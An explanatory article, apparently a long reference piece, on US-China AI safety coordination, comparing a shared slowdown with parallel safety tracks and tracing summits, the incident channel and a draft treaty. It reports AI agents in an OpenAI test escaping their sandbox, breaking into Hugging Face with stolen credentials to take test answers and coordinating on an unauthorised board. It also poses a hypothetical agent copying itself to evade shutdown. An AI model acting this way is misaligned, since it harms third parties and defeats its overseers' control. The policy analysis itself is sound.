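# US-China AI safety coordination: a shared slowdown or parallel safety tracks

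## The two AI powers and the two proposals

US-China AI safety coordination is the attempt by the United States and China to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) while they compete to build it. The two countries make the world's most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. They are also rival superpowers, and each regards AI as a source of economic and military strength. Two proposals dominate the debate. The first is a shared slowdown, in which both countries would limit the pace or scale of frontier development, each on condition that the other did the same. The second is parallel safety tracks, in which each country would reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other did.

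### Who builds frontier AI

Private companies build most of the AI in both countries. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lead on the American side, followed by xAI and Meta. Their Chinese counterparts include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, and 5 from South Korea, which came third. OpenAI alone released 19 and Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the "notable" models by hand, so the tally is a rough guide at best. The gap in test scores looks narrow. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public American model in early December 2026.

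The gap is much wider in money and hardware. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, though Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, warns that the comparison leaves out large Chinese state investment funds. Much of the money buys compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or, more loosely, in chips. Stanford HAI estimated the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

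Because so few firms can make these chips, the US government can restrict their supply. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These chip controls, which also cover some Chinese use of such chips abroad, have changed many times since, but Chinese developers are still short of chips. Three days after Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, as Krywko reported in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (2026).

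Moonshot also published K3's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold most of what a model has learned. The leading American labs keep the weights of their best models on private servers, so customers can use these models but can't download them. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and change an open-weight model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that releasing weights lets a company short of chips draw on computing capacity that others have built. The safety drawback is that the developer can't later recall the weights, monitor their use, or stop someone from removing the safeguards.

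### Why both governments want it

American officials justify their AI policy in terms of a race. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by Asia Times, the White House said that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". The White House's current official web page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, has nearly the same sentence. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) also called the military's adoption of AI a race and set out to build an "AI-first" fighting force.

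The "Super Intelligence" on that web page is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the legal definition stayed the same. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The SI Dialogue, the government talks that the two countries established in September 2026, is therefore about AI in general.

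China's plans read more like industrial policy. The government's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through existing industries to raise growth and cope with demographic problems. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Initiative never mentions superintelligence, or even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this difference in emphasis partly to Beijing's policy and partly to the constraints on Chinese industry.

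Transformer goes further and argues that American companies, some of them seeking contracts or lighter regulation, persuaded Washington that China was racing to build AGI when it was not. That description of China was more accurate in early 2026 than it is now. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026). China could also have military aims alongside its economic ones. Its 2019 defence white paper already described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon.

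### Dangers that cross borders

Some harms from AI would reach both the US and China no matter which country built the system. Cyberattacks are the most familiar example. A criminal gang could download an open-weight model, use it to find flaws in software that hospitals in Ohio and Hunan both run, and lock patient records in both places in one night. In a case of biological misuse, a chatbot could guide a small group through making a pathogen more contagious, and air travelers would spread the outbreak between countries.

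Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot stop or correct. Imagine an AI agent that a company has put in charge of its servers. The agent copies itself onto rented machines in several other countries, and it keeps working there after the company tries to shut it down. This is the danger on which expert opinion divides most, but it is no longer a purely Western worry. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. (Some readers, jacquesthibs notes, take this for the journal's own view and not a change of policy.)

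The risk of military escalation through error predates AI. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. An AI system that shortened the time for such a decision, or replaced the officer, could turn the same mistake into a war.

The United States and China can share these dangers and still threaten each other. If AI makes either country's drones more accurate, that country gains and the other faces a greater threat. Spying and economic pressure also benefit one country at the other's expense. Cyberattacks are both a shared danger and a threat between rivals, because a model that helps a gang rob hospitals can also help an army cut off a rival's electricity.

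One test for telling the two classes apart is whether a country would be glad to see its rival fix the problem. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, which Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt. One country's precautions against a shared danger also protect the other, but with the remaining dangers, a precaution that slows one side may help its rival. Much of the argument between Washington and Beijing comes from confusing the two classes. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen (2026) wrote that declaring a winner would not make shared AI risks disappear. That is true, but it does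 not address the concerns of Americans who mainly fear the Chinese military.

### One test for the two proposals

In a shared slowdown, each country holds back only because the other does, and would start again if the other did. A country on a parallel safety track would take the same precautions without a partner. Either approach can be strict or lax. A government could impose severe limits on its own companies while asking nothing of its rival, which would still be parallel action, and two governments could sign a weak treaty under which each side's restraint still depended on the other's.

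| Arrangement | What each country does | Does its restraint depend on the other's? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Accepts legal limits on frontier development, and may leave if the other cheats | Yes |
| Conditional pause | Stops training larger models for as long as the other stops, with or without a signed text | Yes |
| Limited agreement on one danger | Gives up one practice, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and otherwise builds as it likes | Yes, for that practice only |
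| Information exchange | Tells the other about incidents, threats or ways of testing models | No, though each may share only if the other does |
| Purely domestic rules | Tests, registers or restricts models at home | No |

Information exchange is a form of cooperation that does not require either side to slow down. One example is the incident channel, a direct line for warning the other government of serious AI incidents. American officials announced plans for it just before the September 2026 summit in Washington, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Lim and Kok (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) say it would cover AI incidents that threaten national security. The motive for talking can be selfish. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves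 US security interests*) that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, which is useful even if China promises nothing.

Information also moves through Track II dialogues, in which people outside government, such as scientists and former officials, talk with counterparts from rival countries without committing their governments. R. David Edelman, a guest on Brookings' programme *From Geneva*, has taken part in one on AI and national security for seven years. The programme also covers both sides' concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks.

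Sheehan calls the parallel approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country acts "regardless of what the other does", and a binding agreement would be a bonus. He insists that the talks must not become a bargain in which China does more on safety in return for more American chips. He argues that safety work takes a sustained desire to solve the problem, and that a country that does it as a concession to a foreign power will do it half-heartedly. The test above supports the same conclusion, because such a bargain would turn precautions that China has its own reasons to take into ones that it can withdraw.

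The best-known slowdown plan is only partly a shared slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for "pacing", the current word for deliberately slowing frontier development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) explains that Amodei saw America's lead over China as the limit on how far it could slow down. He therefore wanted to protect the lead with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In that part of the plan, American restraint depends on how far behind China is, not on anything China agrees to do. But Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026), and that part is a shared slowdown. Chinese state media directed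 nearly all their criticism at the measures to contain China and said little about pacing itself.

Many Americans reject any slowdown with an argument that Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he often hears. It holds that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. To answer this, supporters of a shared slowdown have to argue that China would slow down, at least on the right terms. Those who favour parallel tracks can leave China's intentions open and reply that many useful precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, don't require America to slow down much.

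### Three meanings of "feasible"

Both camps call their own proposal feasible and the other one unrealistic, often without saying in what sense. An arrangement is acceptable if both governments would agree to it. It is checkable if each side could find out whether the other was complying, which arms-control specialists call verification. It is sufficient if full compliance would reduce the risk enough.

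A proposal often does well on one of these questions and badly on another. Both governments could accept the incident channel, but neither can easily tell when the other has kept an incident quiet, and a prompt warning does not make the next model any safer. A treaty that forbids training above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold, might reduce the risk a great deal, and inspectors might be able to check compliance, but there is little sign that either government would sign one today. Purely domestic rules don't require a foreign government to consent or inspect, so the first two questions hardly arise, and the main question is whether the rules are sufficient.

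Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are "probably not possible right now" because the two governments would not accept them, and he openly concedes that his own approach "might well prove insufficient". Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but that the two presidents need only create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Sacks is describing what the presidents would accept, and does not say how much that acknowledgement would improve safety.

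The debate has four main positions. Advocates of a shared slowdown believe that neither country can make frontier AI safe while racing, and that each will hold back only if the other does. Advocates of parallel safety tracks would start with the safety measures each government already has reason to take alone. Advocates of keeping the American lead believe that the United States is safer if it stays ahead, and that restraint would be a mistake if it let China catch up. Advocates of the Chinese position put development first and look to the United Nations for governance, because they think no single country, especially the leading one, should write the rules for everyone else.

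## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI since 2023

No agreement between Washington and Beijing limits the pace or scale of frontier AI development. Since 2023 the two governments have endorsed a few principles, tried twice to hold regular talks and promised to warn each other about serious incidents. Only two statements, one on nuclear weapons and one on military action, involve either side giving anything up, and the only public source for the one on military action is an American official.

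### Principles and one meeting, 2023 to 2024

At a British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. It warned that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised cooperation in studying the risks, but set no tasks or deadlines for governments. The summit was the first in a series. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused.

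Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to open government talks on AI. The first meeting took six months to arrange. On May 14, 2024, officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department met a delegation led by the Chinese foreign ministry in Geneva. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round, which had still not taken place when Biden left office.

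The two countries agreed more easily at the United Nations because little was at stake. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among the co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither resolution is binding, and both exclude military uses.

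The clearest commitment came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. The statement names a single act, so it is fairly clear what would violate it. But it does not cover the machines that inform the decision. In the Petrov false alarm, a human was in charge, and the danger came from the machine's warning. The statement also included no way to check compliance, and Biden had two months left in office.

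### The Beijing summit, May 2026

The second attempt at talks began with Trump's state visit to Beijing on May 13–15, 2026, the first by an American president since 2017. He and Xi discussed AI there and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

The official summit documents gave technology little prominence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither side's readout (its official summary of the meeting) explicitly mentioned the contest over technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* of May 17, 2026, opened with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Chinese officials have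 since treated the AI dialogue as one part of that relationship.

Specialists disagreed about the value of the new talks. Stanford's DigiChina project, in its introduction to the forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the channels the leaders had announced. A commentary from Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, crediting the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework. The slow pace gave the doubters some support, since in late July the two sides still had no firm date for the talks, only a plan to meet before Xi's visit to the United States on September 24. The talks would be the first on AI since Trump returned to office 20 months earlier.

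### September: a dialogue and a warning line

The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesman gave no details of the AI discussion. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is standard wording for ongoing trade talks.

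The American side had a more definite aim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on securing the incident channel, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

Security officials and diplomats ran the Geneva talks, while the 2026 dialogue began under the US Treasury and the Chinese commerce ministry. Trade negotiators meet often, which the Geneva delegations never did, but a quarrel over tariffs can now interrupt the AI talks as well. Trade talks are also the natural place for someone to propose the bargain over chips that Sheehan warns against.

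Xi's state visit to Washington followed, from September 23 to 25. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit that Friday night, and the Chinese State Council published its own text on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match almost clause for clause. The countries would hold a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count the session at the trade talks as the first.

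The texts differ in two small ways. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. And although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Chinese text sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so Beijing evidently did not feel bound by the new name. The difference in names matters because the channel depends on both sides understanding the same words.

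The texts share a larger gap. As Stan points out, the fact sheet does not define an incident. If an AI agent belonging to a Chinese company escaped its operators and started copying itself onto servers in Singapore, Beijing might regard this as an embarrassment for the company, while Washington might see it as the kind of event the channel is for. If hackers used an American model to attack a Chinese power grid, it is unclear whether Washington would have to report the misuse, or whether Beijing could use the channel to ask if the American government was behind it.

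The summit also produced a second promise about crises. China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The military and AI lines could easily concern the same event. If an autonomous drone strayed over a warship, it would be both an AI incident and a military one, and officers and AI specialists might each assume the other group was contacting the other country.

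### The limits each side set

Washington quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on AI but that dialogue could not "drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reported. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

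Under Kratsios's line, the United States could in principle still accept a two-country treaty or a conditional pause, since neither has to create a global authority or involve governance by the UN. Trump's objection is more serious for supporters of a shared slowdown because it applies to restraint itself, whoever supervises it.

The Chinese government described the same dialogue differently. On September 28, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue the talks and called them an "important pathway" for developing AI to everyone's benefit, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). He put the talks alongside a global system with the UN at its centre, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Beijing presents the bilateral talks as one route towards global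 governance, while Kratsios said they must not drift in that direction. For now the disagreement does little harm, because the two governments can exchange views on risk without settling who should write the rules. It would matter much more if they tried to write shared rules based on those views.

### Bessent's speech of November 10

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, nine days before the leaders met again. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct line for serious incidents. Bessent expected them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*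 (2026).

The part about testing went beyond the September texts, which had mentioned only an exchange of views, and it has the most direct bearing on safety of anything in the dialogue. If a Chinese laboratory learned a better way to find out whether a model can help build a pathogen, Americans would be safer too. But sharing was only an expectation, and Bessent did not say which tests the governments would share or through which agencies. Some methods are also awkward to share, such as tests for dangerous cyber abilities, because good ones contain examples of dangerous attacks.

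He said that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. Everything he described would fit within parallel safety tracks, in which each country would go on building and testing its own models while knowing somewhat more about what the other had learned.

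Bessent's description of the incident channel had also changed since September. The original American proposal covered incidents that threatened national security. By November, he wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government would then have to tell its main rival that one of its companies had lost control of a system, perhaps before telling its own public. Public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

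### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on November 19 in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the major achievements of the trip. His remarks appear in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

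Bessent has worded the agreement in more than one way, and the versions differ widely in scope. The broadest says humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes, while the narrowest says neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the broad rule but comply with the narrow one, as would a swarm of drones that chooses its own targets after a general has ordered the attack. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe a commander who weighs the evidence for an hour or an operator who has four seconds to press a button.

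The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. His remarks concern AI in general, and the readout does not mention weapons, the SI Dialogue or the incident channel. The one joint decision it records is to draw up an "action plan" for the wider relationship.

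The longer Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Trump wanted more cooperation in agriculture, energy and "super intelligence". The English version leaves that out. The Chinese text uses the American term when reporting Trump's remarks and the ordinary word for AI when reporting Xi's, so the two sides still had no common vocabulary two months after Washington announced one.

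The military clause is missing from the Chinese readout, probably because Xi endorsed human control as a principle and Bessent described its military application as a separate agreement. Beijing published the 2024 nuclear commitment in its own name, so it would probably have recorded a new rule covering all major military action, which is much broader. But a readout can omit things that were said, as Xinhua's English text did with Trump's request for AI cooperation. Until China confirms the military version, it is much weaker than the nuclear statement, which both governments published and which concerns one decision.

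Trump warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent saw no conflict between agreeing on military safeguards and competing in everything else. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip rules three days before the leaders met, but the meeting still went ahead. Beijing was evidently willing to discuss AI risks while the United States was restricting China's supply of chips, though that does not mean it was willing to accept limits.

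### The November round that nobody has described

It is unclear whether the second session of the SI Dialogue took place. On November 17 EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, but neither the reports of his CNBC interview nor the Chinese readouts mention a session, a head of delegation or a result. The month both governments had named passed, and by December 5 there was still no public account of a meeting.

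The officials may have met quietly, the governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, or the session may have been delayed. Chinese state media reported the September session before Xi had left for Washington, and Bessent had good reason to mention another when he listed the trip's achievements. Neither mentioned one, which is some evidence that no separate session took place, but not strong evidence, because a technical meeting between officials makes less news than a summit. There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working.

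A missed date would not by itself end the dialogue, but the Geneva talks failed this way. A second round never took place, though neither side denounced the talks or walked out.

### What a channel is worth before a crisis

Sceptics can fairly say that three summits in seven months have produced very little on AI. The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs in September and described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. Since then, the two governments have not defined an incident or a "major" military action, or published a schedule for the dialogue.

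The usual reply is that contacts can be useful without producing breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. Officials who have already met know whom to call and which facts the other side will ask for. That is hard to learn during a crisis, such as a power grid failure in which each government suspects the other.

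Wang's argument is sound, but it applies only to channels that both governments use. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and Beijing declined. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In both cases contact stopped because of a political decision, which better equipment would not have prevented. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, in the same conversation where he called for coordination on AI. This record suggests that Beijing would be most likely to stop answering during a crisis over Taiwan, when an incident channel would be most useful.

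Officials can reduce that risk by using the channel routinely. If technical staff on both sides exchanged short, mundane reports every month, cutting off contact would be conspicuous, and an urgent message would reach someone who knew the sender. Regular sessions of the SI Dialogue matter more for this purpose than another statement from the two presidents, so the uncertainty about November is more worrying than the lack of detail in the summit texts.

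Trump and Xi have one more chance to repair this in 2026. Their fourth meeting of the year is due in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies at Trump's golf club in Miami. Tariffs will be the most pressing topic. The leaders extended their trade truce by only two months in September, and Reuters expected them to settle its future in Miami, along with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. The G20 as a whole is unlikely to agree on new AI rules there, since the United States is the host and has asked the group not to govern AI, as Stan reported. But the two presidents can name the officials who will answer the incident line, or set a date for the next session, without the G20's consent.

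## The case for a shared slowdown

Supporters of a shared slowdown fear that a warning through the incident channel could come too late, so they want both countries to agree beforehand to build less, or to build more slowly. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to keep AI systems much stronger than today's under control.
2. Finding out will take time.
3. Competition between companies, and between countries, takes that time away.
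4. So the main competitors have to slow down together.

Each step has its critics, and they are mostly different people.

### Why control looks unsolved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group, has long argued that superintelligence, in the researchers' sense, would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its staff members Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from how models are made. Developers adjust a model's weights until its outputs score well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. No one can tell from the finished weights why the model made a given choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Developers also haven't solved problems that are much easier: users can still talk models past their safeguards, and models still exploit loopholes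 in their tasks and lie about it. Scher and colleagues see no reason to expect better results with a system that can outthink its testers and whose first failure might be permanent.

In July 2026, OpenAI gave supporters of a slowdown an example. It was testing two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them onto the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

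The full scale of the attack emerged in August, when the evaluation group METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded in its report that it had missed earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments.

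The incident is limited evidence for a shared slowdown. The agents were cheating on a test, not seizing power, and an ordinary security team stopped them. The missed signs also point to carelessness, which OpenAI could fix without anyone else slowing down. But OpenAI was careless despite being one of the richest AI companies in the world, and its models were still weak enough for Hugging Face to stop.

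Estimates of how likely the worst outcome is are rough. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control, Fortune (2026) reported. The second outcome is a subset of the first and can't be more likely, so these figures reflect unease more than calculation. Scher and colleagues still reason from 10 percent and point out that no regulator would accept such odds from a nuclear plant, which would be true even if the number were much lower.

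### Why no one wants to slow down alone

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. The petition, reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

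OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and the number of signers later passed 1,300. On the first day, signers made up about 4 percent of employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10 percent at Anthropic, according to a tally based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Many were senior, so the petition is good evidence of what research leaders fear but weaker evidence of what the whole workforce thinks. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it was far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes.

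Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down while its rivals race loses customers and any say in how AI turns out, while one that races as its rivals slow down can take the lead. Each company therefore has reason to race whatever its rivals do, even if every company would prefer that they all went slower. Three state legislators behind AI safety laws wrote in a September letter that coordinated pacing is probably the only mechanism able to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

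Companies can pause alone for a short time, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with some training after the summer's incidents, but a long pause is harder. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and Raschka's more recent comparison suggests it could happen sooner. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a developer in another country might catch up after a couple of years. Scher and colleagues' plan therefore begins with the United States and China but must eventually include every country.

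### Which step each critic rejects

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, in effect treats controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem. According to Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026), he argues that open models are safer because outsiders can audit them, find weaknesses and build defences, and that a world with one dominant model would be fragile. In Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presents widely available AI as a safeguard against a few companies and governments controlling the future. Supporters of a slowdown can answer Huang that outside auditors cannot read a model's weights any better than its developer can. Zuckerberg's objection is harder to answer, because a slowdown could leave a few governments with a great deal of control.

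Other critics accept the danger but doubt that waiting helps. One version of their argument, in a digest by the Improve the News Foundation, is that defences against misuse need hands-on experience, so a pause would make things worse. A more sophisticated version is that AI itself should do the safety research, which requires building stronger AI first. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI weak enough to trust may be too weak to solve the problem, while one strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. Both positions have some merit. One commentator whom thezvi quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers. Researchers can do more with six extra months if they have such tools, which favours slowing down at a well-chosen moment over stopping as early as possible.

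Hardly anyone denies that the US and China are competing over AI, but Bessent rejects the conclusion that they should slow down together. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for that September's talks from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes him as saying on September 8 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". Amodei would slow down, but only as far as the American lead allows. Advocates of parallel tracks argue that the most useful precautions don't have to wait for a partner.

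### A ban, a framework and four kinds of slowdown

An earlier appeal was more demanding than the petition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (again in the researchers' sense) until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Almost 65,000 people signed within about ten days. The institute lists eight Nobel laureates, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the former Democratic official Susan Rice among the signatories.

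At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. A strict baseline might slow developers down, but Guterres did not ask for a limit on speed or scale. Kratsios had already rejected the kind of global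 governance Guterres proposed.

People who sound like allies may want quite different things. A halt would stop frontier AI from becoming more capable. It would have to bind researchers as well as the companies that train models, because better methods can produce more capable models with the same chips.

A cap on training scale limits only the size of a training run. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, three years after the cap was set, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. Without limits on research, a cap therefore delays stronger models but doesn't prevent them.

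The two governments could limit the pace of AI development directly. They might agree, for example, that the largest training run could at most double in size each year, or that developers had to wait six months between generations of models. Either rule is easy to state, but neither measures the jumps in ability that people worry about, since a new method can produce one without a larger training run.

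A conditional commitment, in which the parties agree on warning signs and promise to stop if one appears, does not require anyone to stop today. *Coordinated Pausing* describes such a scheme for companies, based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought developers should pause if tests found sufficiently dangerous ones. The main difficulty is deciding when a warning sign has appeared. OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level in its own safety policy. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed that line, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Two rival governments would find it even harder to agree on whether a warning sign had appeared.

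### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a halt in the form of a fifteen-article treaty, modelled largely on nuclear and chemical arms control. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Other countries would join as parties, and some could gain Council seats if the first two agreed. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either government could veto those changes. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could accept the rules without signing, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

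The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce such a system, the limits apply to computation:

| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
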